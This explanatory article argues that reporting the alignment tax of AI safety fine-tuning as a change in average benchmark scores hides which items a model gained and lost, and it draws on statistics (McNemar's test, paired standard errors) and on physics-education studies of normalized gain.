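# Reporting who gained and who lost: the distribution of capability changes after safety fine-tuning of AI models

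## Safety fine-tuning and the average score that usually describes its cost

Safety fine-tuning trains an existing language model further to reduce harmful behaviour, for example by teaching it to refuse requests for malware. It can also change how well the model recalls facts, solves equations or follows instructions. Researchers call any resulting loss of general ability the alignment tax, or safety tax, and usually report it as a change in the model's average score on each test.

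A language model is a program that generates text one fragment at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next fragment, then chooses one. The model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine these probabilities. Developers first set the weights by training the model on a very large amount of text. All later changes to the weights are called post-training, which includes safety fine-tuning as well as training to follow instructions and to work through hard problems step by step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, found that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used, and less from making models larger.

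Developers save a model's weights during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Comparing two checkpoints of the same model shows the effect of the training between them. For example, *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) compares a multilingual model at the end of one training stage with the same model 40 steps into the next. Its score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 48.69 to 84.76, while its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose only from 72.92 to 74.38.

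MATH is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Each question or task is an item. A subgroup is a set of items that share a feature, such as a subject or a language, or a group of users. Work on safety fine-tuning often uses the benchmarks MMLU and HellaSwag. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. On both, each answer is right or wrong, and the score is the percentage right.

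### How developers make a model safer

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers collect prompts, write or generate the response they want for each, and adjust the model's weights to make that response more likely. For safety, the desired response is often a refusal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes most methods as pairing prompts on sensitive topics with refusals. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, developers can supply the reasoning too, so that the model learns to assess a request before declining it.

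Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. A popular version is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) applies DPO to pairs of one safe and one unsafe response. The training raises the probability of the safe response relative to the unsafe one. It measures both probabilities against a frozen copy of the starting model and penalizes the new model for moving too far from that copy. The result depends a good deal on the pairs. When Kumar and colleagues ran an automated judge over two widely used public datasets, it rated 82% of the "chosen" responses in one as unsafe and 87% of the "rejected" responses in the other as safe. They kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

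In reinforcement learning, the model writes several of its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model as the grader and combines four scores for each answer to a harmful prompt. The scores cover whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the text is free of malicious content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer includes constructive advice. The procedure begins with a round of supervised fine-tuning, and combining the two methods is common.

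All of these methods change weights that the model's other abilities depend on. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that this explains part of the alignment tax, because an adjustment that makes refusals more likely can also make factual answers worse. They mention poorly calibrated refusals, the choice of data and the sensitivity of benchmarks as other possible causes.

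### The tax as a difference of two averages

To measure the tax, researchers run the same benchmarks on the checkpoint from before the safety training and on the checkpoint from after it, and subtract. Sun, Zhang and colleagues define it in just this way, as the score before minus the score after. Take a benchmark of N items. Let *a*ᵢ be 1 if the earlier checkpoint gets item *i* right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let *b*ᵢ be the same for the later checkpoint. Then

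$$\text{alignment tax} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i$$

Each term on the right is a mean, so the tax is a difference of two means. It can be computed from the totals of two separate runs, without matching results item by item. The net change is accuracy after training minus accuracy before, in percentage points, which is the tax with the sign reversed. A model that falls from 71% to 70% has a tax of one point and a net change of minus one.

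Sun, Liu and colleagues define the tax slightly differently. They replace accuracy with an expected score, the average over reasoning problems and over the answers the model might give to each. They also set the tax to zero whenever the later model does at least as well as the earlier one. A model that improves slightly on average therefore has a tax of zero, however many problems it can no longer solve.

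Sun, Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on safety data to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Its score on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, rose from 56.59 to 97.27. MMLU fell from 71.07 to 70.00, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 67.28 to 57.12. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 22.90 to 24.58. The tax was therefore about one point, about ten points or slightly negative, depending on the benchmark.

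Averaging again across benchmarks makes the result harder to interpret. Sun, Zhang and colleagues' table gives the same fine-tuned model an "average gain" of 20.19, which is the mean of its percentage changes on ten safety and general benchmarks. WildChat, one of the safety benchmarks, rose from 15.80 to 50.00, an increase of 216%. Without it, the other nine fell by an average of about 1.6%. They tell readers to treat the individual scores as the primary evidence.

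Researchers don't all agree that the tax is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues define it as a loss of general performance that always follows fine-tuning on safety data, which seems too strong. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that after a safety fine-tuning method was applied to four small models, their MMLU scores changed by between −3.15 and +0.69 points, while their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by 9 to 14 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term more broadly, counting the difficulty of implementing a safety technique as part of its tax, and many researchers apply the term to everything a model loses in post-training.

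### A typical capability table

The paper by Kumar and colleagues illustrates normal practice, though it is more careful than much of it. They propose a new form of DPO that sorts the training pairs from easy to hard and trains on them in three stages. They compare it with standard DPO on three models of eight or nine billion weights, in versions stripped of their built-in refusals. Averaged over the models and three safety benchmarks, the rate of harmful responses is 23.5% under standard DPO and 9.9% under the new method. To check that the models kept their general ability, they report accuracy on MMLU and HellaSwag, as a mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

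| Model | MMLU, standard DPO | MMLU, new method | HellaSwag, standard DPO | HellaSwag, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 59.9 ± 0.3 | 57.9 ± 0.3 | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 56.5 ± 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.0 ± 0.1 | 70.1 ± 0.0 | 79.1 ± 0.2 | 80.0 ± 0.1 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 62.9 ± 0.1 | 59.9 ± 0.6 | 70.1 ± 0.8 | 70.3 ± 0.5 |

MMLU is lower under the new method on every model, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Those gaps are several times the spread between runs, so chance differences in training probably don't explain them. The HellaSwag results are less clear. The 3.2-point drop on LLaMA-3-8B is the largest change in the table, but the runs behind it also vary the most, and the 0.2-point rise on Yi-1.5-9B could easily be due to chance. The spread reflects only variation from training, because the three runs differ in their random starting values and the order of the training examples. Each resulting model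 was evaluated once on each benchmark, so the table doesn't show how much a score would change if the same model were tested again.

It also doesn't give the alignment tax. There is no row for the models before safety training, so the figures are the extra cost of one safety method over another. Standard DPO may already have cost five points, or none. (The table of harmful responses in the same paper does have a row for the untrained models.)

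A reader also can't tell which questions changed. The 2.0-point drop on LLaMA-3-8B means 20 fewer right answers per thousand questions. The new method could have lost 20 and gained none, or lost 120 and gained 100, and the mean would be the same. Kumar and colleagues do report the harmful response rate for each category of request. For malware and cyberattacks, it falls from 24.2% to 3.8%. They don't break down the drop in right answers by subject or in any other way.

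### Three comparisons that share a name

Researchers use "alignment tax" for at least three different before-and-after comparisons, and a number from one can't stand in for a number from another.

The narrowest comparison is between a model immediately before and immediately after safety fine-tuning. The Llama 3.1 figures above are of this kind, as are those in *Addition by Subtraction*. The formal definition in Sun, Zhang and colleagues starts from a pre-trained model, but their experiments start from "Instruct" releases, which had already been through the developer's own post-training, so they measure the capability lost in a further round of safety training.

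A much broader comparison is between the base model, as it stands at the end of pretraining, and the finished product. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives the average score on a set of multiple-choice exams as 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI concluded that post-training did not substantially alter the model's capability. Scores on some individual exams changed more, with the SAT writing score falling from 90.9% to 84.1% and the score on a chemistry olympiad paper rising from 51.7% to 63.3%.

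*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) makes the same comparison item by item. It tested whether Gemma 4, an open Google model, prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, using 121,305 items in many languages. Post-training turned 14.5% of all items from right to wrong (the loss share) and 2.9% from wrong to right (the gain share). The difference, 11.6 points, is the tax. Safety training may account for all, some or none of it, because post-training also taught the model to hold conversations and follow instructions. Outsiders usually can't separate these effects. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) notes that Meta, for example, combines instruction tuning, safety filtering and other steps in its models and releases no checkpoints from the intermediate stages.

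The third kind of comparison is between successive releases of a model. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and found average accuracies of 37.0% and 38.6%, respectively. A developer can change the training data, the methods and the safety policy between releases, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to any one of them.

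Much of the evidence on individual items comes from the two broader comparisons. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest studies, covers almost 30 combinations of model and training, including instruction tuning and reasoning training, but does not isolate safety fine-tuning. Such work can establish how much an average hides and how to count it, but not how much of the damage safety training causes.

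Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, compare publishing only a benchmark's overall score to publishing an exam average without the students' answers. Physics teachers have long faced that problem, because many give students the same test at the start and end of a course. A common choice is the Force Concept Inventory, which has 30 multiple-choice questions on mechanics. *Polarising questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2021) describes a procedure in which students get no feedback after the first sitting and don't know that a second is coming. Teachers then often summarize the results as the class's normalized gain, the rise in score divided by the largest possible rise. Zu (2026) points out in *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum* that two classes can have the same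 normalized gain even if students at every level improve in one, while in the other the weakest students improve a great deal and some of the strongest get worse.

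## Why an average change cannot show which items improved and which got worse

In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 1,000 questions before and after safety fine-tuning. The model gets 700 right before and 720 right after, so its accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. The developer then matches the two sets of results question by question, which sorts the questions into four groups.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
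|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 610 | 90 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 110 | 190 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The model gained 110 questions and lost 90. That makes the gain share 11% and the loss share 9%, and the difference between them is the two-point rise. The same relation holds for any such table. Let *a* be the accuracy before and *b* the accuracy after, and let *r* be the share of items that are right both times, *g* the gain share and *l* the loss share. The items that were right before either stayed right or became losses, so *a* = *r* + *l*. The items that are right after either stayed right or are gains, so *b* = *r* + *g*. Subtracting gives

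$$b - a = (r + g) - (r + l) = g - l$$

The items that stayed right cancel out, and the items that stayed wrong never enter.

The gain and loss rates use different denominators. The model lost 90 of the 700 questions it had right, a loss rate of 12.9%, and gained 110 of the 300 it had wrong, a gain rate of 36.7%. People who already relied on the earlier checkpoint should probably look at the loss rate first, because about one in eight of that checkpoint's right answers is now wrong.

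### What the two accuracies reveal about losses

Someone who has only the two accuracies can still put limits on the losses. Every lost item was right before, so the loss share can't exceed *a*. Every lost item is also wrong after, so it can't exceed 1 − *b*. If accuracy fell, there must be at least enough losses to account for the fall, which is *a* − *b*. Together,

$$\max(0,\; a-b) \;\le\; l \;\le\; \min(a,\; 1-b)$$

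The two scores alone cannot narrow the range of possible losses any further. When accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, the share of all items that went from right to wrong could be anywhere from 0 to 18%. In the example, that range is 0 to 280 questions, and the two scores cannot show that the true figure is 90.

The range of possible losses is widest when both accuracies are near 50%, and it shrinks as they approach 0 or 100%. If the later checkpoint scores 97%, at most 3% of the items can be losses, however much the training changed the model. Large hidden losses are therefore mainly a concern on benchmarks of medium difficulty.

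Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the same limits for experiments on people. Suppose half of a website's users click a button under the old design and half click under the new one. The new design may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who wouldn't have clicked under the old one and put off every user who would have. Kallus argues that a zero average effect isn't enough to call a change harmless. In his setting the uncertainty is permanent, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done under the other design.

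Developers of language models can largely avoid this problem because they have both checkpoints and can fill in the whole table by giving each one the same questions. The table still needs careful reading, since some answers would change even if the same model were tested twice. When a developer publishes only the averages, everyone else is left with the limits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many benchmarks on a common scale, works from average scores because item-level results are unavailable for many of them.

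### Breaking the score down by subject

A developer who doesn't want to publish a result for every question could publish a score for each subject. Here are the same 1,000 questions by subject:

| Subject | Items | Right before | Right after | Gains | Losses | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 300 | 180 | 240 | 70 | 10 | +20.0 |
| Law | 250 | 190 | 195 | 20 | 15 | +2.0 |
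| History | 200 | 150 | 150 | 12 | 12 | 0.0 |
| Medicine | 150 | 110 | 90 | 6 | 26 | −13.3 |
| Biology | 100 | 70 | 45 | 2 | 27 | −25.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 720 | 110 | 90 | +2.0 |

The average score rises by 2 points even though the biology score falls by 25. Mathematics has three times as many questions as biology, and its large gain outweighs the losses in biology and medicine.

Subject scores also narrow the possible range of losses. The model has 20 fewer right answers in medicine and 25 fewer in biology after fine-tuning, so it must have lost at least 45 questions. The overall score alone gave a minimum of zero. Kallus proves that finer breakdowns never widen the limits, but they don't always tighten both. In this example, the maximum stays at 280 because in every subject fewer questions are wrong after fine-tuning than were right before it.

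The average change within each subject has the same problem. History has 150 right answers both before and after fine-tuning, which is compatible with anything from 0 to 50 losses. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) make this point about medical and social policy in *Path-specific harm decomposition*. An average effect within a subgroup still compares two means, so it doesn't give the fraction of individuals who ended up worse off.

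They also construct a case that applies to models with several stages of post-training. A treatment's direct effect harms half of a population and helps the other half, while its side effect does the reverse, so nobody is worse off overall. Similarly, a model could get worse on some items during instruction tuning and recover during safety fine-tuning, while improving on other items and then losing that improvement. A table comparing the first checkpoint with the last would show no change on any of those items.

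### How flips make the average less certain

A flip is an item whose result changes in either direction. Flips that cancel out in the average change still affect how precisely anyone can measure that average.

Score each item +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for no change. The mean of these scores is the net change, *g* − *l*. Their squares are 1 for every flip and 0 for everything else, so the mean of the squares is *g* + *l*. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Dividing it by the number of items, *N*, and taking the square root gives the paired standard error:

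$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{g + l - (g - l)^2}{N}}$$

A standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from testing one sample of questions rather than another. In the example, it is the square root of 0.1996/1,000, or about 1.4 points. The usual 95% interval for the net change therefore runs from about −0.8 to +4.8 points, so the two-point rise could easily be due to chance in which questions the benchmark includes.

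The formula is called "paired" because it uses both results for each item. When a developer publishes only the two averages, even the average change is harder to judge, because an analyst must treat the averages as if they came from separate sets of questions. That gives a standard error of 2.0 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired version wherever two models answer the same questions, since it requires no extra data and is almost always more precise. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at 50% accuracy and with flips on 10% of items, ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

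McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave a simple test for this situation. If training made no difference on average, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The difference between gains and losses then has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the number of flips, so the test divides one by the other:

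$$z = \frac{\text{gains} - \text{losses}}{\sqrt{\text{gains} + \text{losses}}}$$

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. With 110 gains and 90 losses, *z* is 20 divided by the square root of 200, or about 1.4. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. With 25 gains and 5 losses, the net change is still two points, but *z* is about 3.7, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3 times in 10,000. The formula doesn't include items that stayed the same.

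Kübler and colleagues apply a one-sided version of the test to models compressed by storing their numbers less precisely. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions. One compressed version had 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, a drop of 0.79 points. If it were as accurate as the original, a drop at least that large would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 tries. Another version had nearly as many flips, but its 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains roughly balanced, and the test found no decline. Kübler and colleagues conclude that there are no accuracy concerns about this second version. That is fair if average accuracy is what matters, but the test wasn't designed to show whether any of the 1,095 losses were real or important.

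More flips also mean that a benchmark needs more questions to detect the same net change. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) calculate the smallest net change that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% threshold. This minimum is at most about 2.8 times the square root of (flip share ÷ number of questions). In the invented example, where 20% of 1,000 questions flip, it is at most about 4.0 points. Detecting a two-point change as reliably would take roughly 3,900 questions. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, but his calculation is for a three-point difference and assumes less variation between the models.

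Zhuang and colleagues advise developers to publish the numbers of gains and losses, which are enough to run McNemar's test. They couldn't run the test on their own experiments because they hadn't kept the result for each question.

In the example, *z* is only 1.4 overall, but it is 6.7 for mathematics, −3.5 for medicine and −4.6 for biology. An analyst who looks at many subjects and picks out the worst will sometimes find a large drop by luck, so the threshold has to be stricter. Kübler and colleagues account for this with a "max drop" test, which simulates the experiment many times, treating every flip as a coin toss, and counts how often the worst simulated task looks as bad as the worst one in the real data. In their simulations, a pooled test, which combines all the flips into one table, was better at detecting a small decline spread over every task, and the max drop test was better when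 only one task had declined. On the invented example, a pooled test would detect no decline because gains outnumber losses, while the max drop test would flag biology.

### Are items interchangeable?

So far the argument has assumed that it matters which items a model loses. Harmon and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that one piece of knowledge can't replace another. In their view, a model that forgets one US president hasn't made up for it by learning another, and recalling a rule from one programming library doesn't help someone who needs the syntax of a different one. They say the usual comparison of averages treats a benchmark as a single task made up of interchangeable samples, as it might be if the task were to recognize cats in photographs. If they are right, subtracting losses from gains is a mistake.

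Most work on the statistics of evaluation instead treats individual questions only as evidence about an underlying skill. Miller, for example, imagines a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an infinite population of possible questions and uses the score to estimate that skill. Similarly, a pollster estimating support for a candidate doesn't mind if one respondent switches sides as long as another switches the other way. Miller, writing before Harmon and colleagues, does recommend comparing models question by question, but only to estimate the difference in means more precisely.

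Later papers build on the same approach. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends it to more than two models and includes Miller's paired test as a special case. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, treats each score as a noisy estimate of a population quantity. It re-analyzes one public comparison of models and finds that a third of the score gaps between models ranked next to each other are not statistically significant.

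Which view is right depends on the items. Miller's seems correct for multiplication problems. Nobody needs the product of 347 and 862 in particular, so a model that stops solving that problem but starts solving a similar one is as useful as before. Harmon and colleagues are surely right about drug interactions. A doctor asks about two specific drugs, and if a model can no longer answer correctly, being able to answer about another pair doesn't make it safer. Broad benchmarks such as MMLU contain both kinds of question, so neither view applies to every item.

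Even where a skill is the target, the mean depends on the mix of questions. The model in the example improves by 2.0 points if every question counts equally, but gets worse by 3.3 points if every subject counts equally. Neither weighting is the natural one, and a medical school would want a third. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a similar difficulty with whole benchmarks, because splitting one into two similar halves would in effect double its weight.

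The sampling view also assumes that questions are drawn independently, but questions on the same subject often aren't. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times as large as the ordinary one. Zhuang and colleagues warn that the subjects in MMLU also weaken the independence assumption. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

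If we treat the five subjects in the example as a sample of all possible subjects, Miller's clustered formula raises the standard error of the net change from 1.4 points to about 6.5. Five groups are too few for that estimate to be reliable, but a larger standard error makes sense. When one subject rises by 20 points and another falls by 25, the average is very little help in predicting how the model would do on a sixth subject.

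The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the loss share is also a population quantity that a sample can estimate. In the example it is 9%, with a standard error of 0.9 points if the questions are independent draws. Someone can accept everything Miller says about sampling and still decide that the fraction of knowledge lost matters more than the net change. Harmon and colleagues also need sampling, because no benchmark covers every fact that a model might forget.

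A better objection to counting losses is that an answer may change from right to wrong without the model losing a fact. Harmon and colleagues point out that if two models guessed independently on yes-or-no questions, 25% of the answers would count as losses, though neither model knew anything. They also allow that a model may still have the knowledge but fail to produce it when asked. A two-point rise in the mean could also come from a small, uniform improvement, one of three possible patterns that *Beyond the Mean* lists. If training raised the chance of a right answer by two points on every question, comparing one run before training with one run after would still show both gains and losses, but all the losses would be noise and the mean would fully summarize the change.

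## Physics courses: what students gained and what they lost

Physics education researchers have matched before-and-after answers from tens of thousands of students, many of them on the Force Concept Inventory (FCI). Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer published this test in 1992. It has 30 five-option questions on motion, forces and Newton's three laws, and the wrong options match mistakes that students often make in interviews. One question asks what happens if someone pushing a box along the ground at constant speed starts pushing twice as hard. The box keeps speeding up, but most students expect it to settle at a new, higher speed. Pawl reported in *What can normalized gain reveal about individual learning on the FCI?* (2015) that only 20 of his 213 mechanics students answered this question correctly before the course.

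The raw rise in score is a poor way to compare courses, because a class that starts at 80% has only 20 points left to gain. Hake (1998) therefore used normalized gain instead:

$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{100\% - \text{pre}}$$

Here "pre" and "post" are the class's average scores. A class that goes from 40% to 70% has gained 30 of the 60 points available to it, so its normalized gain is 0.5. Hake collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students. Traditional lecture courses averaged 0.23, and all of them were below 0.3. Courses where students actively worked through ideas in class averaged 0.48. The correlation between a class's starting score and its normalized gain was only 0.02, so Hake argued that the measure could fairly compare very different classes. The survey became central evidence for interactive teaching, and normalized gain became the field's standard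 measure.

### The losses inside a normalized gain

Teachers often describe normalized gain as the share of what students could have learned that they did learn. That is correct only if no right answer becomes wrong. Let *p* be the fraction of answers that were right before the course, *G* the gain rate and *L* the loss rate. After the course, the right answers are those that students kept plus those that they gained:

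$$\text{post} = p(1 - L) + (1 - p)G$$

Subtracting *p* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *p* gives

$$g = G - L\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Dellwo (2010) derives this formula in *Course assessment using multi-stage pre/post testing and the components of normalized change* and uses it to compare courses. Suppose a class starts at 50%, corrects half of its wrong answers and loses a fifth of its right ones. Out of every 100 answers, it gains 25 and loses 10, so it finishes at 65% with a normalized gain of 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. Another class that starts at 50%, corrects 30% of its wrong answers and loses none of its right ones finishes with the same score and normalized gain.

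The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of a right answer before the course, so a given loss rate lowers the normalized gain more when a class starts with a high score. At a starting score of 80%, the odds are 4, and a loss rate of 10% cancels a gain rate of 40%. Dowd (2011), using data from more than 12,000 students, lists losses in high-scoring classes among the pitfalls of reporting a single gain. Language models often start with high scores too. The invented model that rose from 70% to 72% had a gain rate of 36.7% and a loss rate of 12.9%, but its normalized gain is only 0.07.

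Dellwo proposes calling one course more effective than another only if it has both a higher gain rate and a smaller loss term. Otherwise he considers the two courses not comparable. By this rule, Hake's averages rule out lecture courses having been more effective on average. They don't show that interactive courses were better in both respects, since those courses could have produced more losses along with many more gains. Dellwo didn't have the gain and loss rates needed to check whether they were.

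He did have them for his own calculus course at the United States Merchant Marine Academy. Over seven years, 125 students took a 24-question test on the first day and then saw each question twice more in quizzes. They got 14% of their initially right answers wrong on the first repeat but only 8% on the second, so they must have recovered some of the lost answers in between. The gain rate rose from 60% to 81% between the two repeats. Comparing only the first day with the second repeat would have missed the temporary losses.

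### Two ways to average a class

Researchers calculate "average normalized gain" in two ways. Hake used the class's average scores, while others calculate a normalized gain for each student and average those. PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, warns that the results can differ by as much as 10% and that most researchers don't say which method they used. Some give Hake's formula but average the students' individual gains instead.

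On a physics teachers' mailing list, Hake (2006) answered a question about a class of two. Student A goes from 75% to 95%, and student B goes from 0 to 50%. Their individual normalized gains are 0.8 and 0.5, which average 0.65. The class average goes from 37.5% to 72.5%, a normalized gain of 0.56. Hake's method gives this lower figure because it in effect weights each student by how much room they had to improve. B had 100 points of room and A had 25, so B counts four times as much.

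Bao (2006), in *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations*, suggested that the difference between the average of individual gains and the class figure could show which students improved more. If the average of individual gains is higher, Bao infers that students who started low improved by about as much as the others, or by less. If it is lower, they probably improved by more. He simulated classes of 100 students whose average rose by 20 points from 39%, which gives a class figure of 0.33 however the improvement is distributed. The average of individual gains was 0.355 when every student rose by the same number of points, 0.388 when the stronger students pulled far ahead, and between 0.256 and 0.286 when weak and strong students changed places.

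In a class of 105 students at Ohio State University, the class figure was 0.435 and the average of individual gains was 0.364. Bao's plot of the class shows that they differed because many weaker students improved a lot, while quite a few students with medium or high starting scores stayed level or got worse.

The relationship follows exactly from the two definitions. Write *g* for the class figure, *ḡ* for the average of individual gains and *p* for the class's average starting score. Then

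$$\bar{g} - g = \frac{\text{covariance of starting score and individual gain}}{1 - p}$$

The covariance is positive when students who start higher tend to have higher normalized gains, and negative when they tend to have lower ones. In Hake's class of two it is 0.056, and dividing by 0.625 gives the difference of 0.09. The comparison therefore reveals a trend in normalized gains, not in points. In one of Bao's simulations, the weaker students improved by slightly more points than the stronger ones, yet the average of individual gains was still the higher number. The comparison also can't show how much students with the same starting score differ from one another.

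Averaging individual gains also exaggerates some falls. A student who goes from 27 to 24 right answers on the FCI has an individual gain of −3/3, or −1, which cancels out a classmate who goes from 10 to a perfect 30. Marx and Cummings (2007), in *Normalized Change*, fix this by treating students whose scores fall separately. A rise is still divided by the largest possible rise, but a fall is divided by the largest possible fall:

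$$c = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{100\% - \text{pre}} & \text{if the score rises} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{\text{pre}} & \text{if the score falls} \end{cases}$$

The student who fell from 27 to 24 now scores −3/27, or −0.11, and nobody can score below −1. A student whose score doesn't change gets zero, except that Marx and Cummings leave out students who score 0 or 100% on both tests. Normalized change is better for comparing students, but it is still calculated from each student's total, so someone who gains five correct answers and loses five others gets zero.

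### Which students lose right answers

In *Losing it*, Miller, Lasry and colleagues (2010) looked for losses in data from the first five years of Peer Instruction at Harvard. In this method, students answer a question in class, discuss it with their neighbours and answer again. The loss rate was above zero and was higher among students with low starting scores. The researchers called the results preliminary and left open whether losses would change any conclusions already drawn from normalized gains.

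Lasry, Guillemette and Mazur followed this up in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (2014), with more than 13,000 students. Students with higher initial scores corrected a larger share of their wrong answers and lost a smaller share of their right ones. Parmentier and Lamine argue in *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (2015) that this does not mean stronger students learn more and forget less, because their model produces a similar pattern even when nobody learns anything.

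Later in 2014, Chini and Pond tested whether the pattern holds within one university in *Comparing Traditional and Studio Courses through Gains and Losses*. They also list the explanations Lasry and his co-authors offered for the losses: teaching might confuse students, new knowledge might be fragile and depend on how a question is worded, or students might need some correct ideas before they can add others. If any of these is right, the way a course is taught should affect its losses.

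Chini and Pond had FCI results for more than 5,500 students at the University of Central Florida, over seven semesters. Traditional courses had three hours each of lectures and laboratory work a week. Studio courses mixed lectures, experiments and group work in the same sessions. "Mini-studio" courses kept the lectures but replaced the traditional laboratory with three hours of student-centred work on concepts, problems and experiments. Some courses used calculus and others used only algebra.

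In every type of course, students who started higher had higher gain rates and lower loss rates. Averaged over course sections, the algebra-based courses had a gain rate of 33.5% and a loss rate of 38.4%, while the calculus-based courses had a gain rate of 40.9% and a loss rate of 21.0%. Students in the algebra-based courses therefore lost a larger share of their right answers than they corrected of their wrong ones. A class can still improve at those rates if it starts low enough. One that starts at 60% would fall, but one that starts at 25% would rise to about 41%, because it has three times as many wrong answers to correct as right answers to lose.

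Gains differed more between course types than losses did. In the algebra-based courses, mini-studio students gained more than students in traditional courses by about 0.47 standard deviations and lost less by about 0.25. Full-studio students gained more by 0.21, but their losses were about the same as in traditional courses. In the calculus-based courses, the studio's advantage was 0.14 on gains and only 0.06 on losses. These differences are modest and the groups weren't randomly assigned, so they provide little evidence about what caused the losses, but they count against the idea that looser guidance makes beginners lose more.

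The test may also have been a poor match for the calculus-based studio. Most of the studio's sections followed a curriculum called Matter and Interactions, and Chini and Pond warn that the FCI may not suit it. *Extending and Evaluating and Novel Course Reform of introductory Mechanics* (2011) compares that curriculum with a traditional course at Georgia Tech, question by question. Students in the traditional course improved on all 30 questions, and Matter and Interactions students improved on 27. The traditional course was also ahead in all five groups of concepts, with the largest leads in kinematics and identifying forces. Students in the newer course may have learned things that the FCI doesn't test, just as a model may improve at tasks that aren't in a benchmark.

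### Students the average describes badly

Pawl asked whether a class's normalized gain describes its individual students well. If every student had the same normalized gain *g*, a plot of each student's rise in score against their starting score would be a straight line. The line would have a slope of −*g* and reach zero at a starting score of 30, the maximum.

Pawl tried this with his 213 students at the University of Wisconsin–Platteville. For the 29 who started with 20 or more right answers, a straight line explained 57% of the variation. The line reached zero at a starting score of about 29, and its slope of −0.67 was statistically consistent with the group's normalized gain of 0.56. For the other 184, the best line explained about 3% of the variation, was much too flat, and reached zero at an impossible starting score of 47. This group had a normalized gain of 0.32, but he says it would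 be misleading to claim that these students learned about 30% of what they hadn't known, because they varied so much.

The test's ceiling may explain part of the better fit among strong students. A student who starts with 26 right answers can gain at most 4, which leaves little room to differ from the others. The cut-off at 20 is also rough, with only 29 students. Still, 86% of the students were in the group that the average describes badly.

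Pawl suspected that particular misconceptions were holding some students back. He grouped students by their answer to each question before the course and compared the groups' normalized gains on the whole test. Those who thought a kicked puck keeps speeding up for a while after the kick had a gain of 0.24, compared with 0.32 for all 184 students. Three wrong answers of this kind stood out, and 79 students had given at least one of them. In this exploratory analysis, Pawl used a loose threshold for significance and compared many groups, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

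In a different kind of class, Zu found that gains were concentrated among the weakest students. He tested 135 trainee primary school teachers on electric circuits before and after seven weeks of teaching, and their average score rose from 7.0 to 9.6 out of 29. He then ranked them by starting score and divided the average normalized gain at each rank by that of the whole class. A straight-line summary of these ratios falls from about 1.9 for the students who started lowest to about 0.1 for those who started highest.

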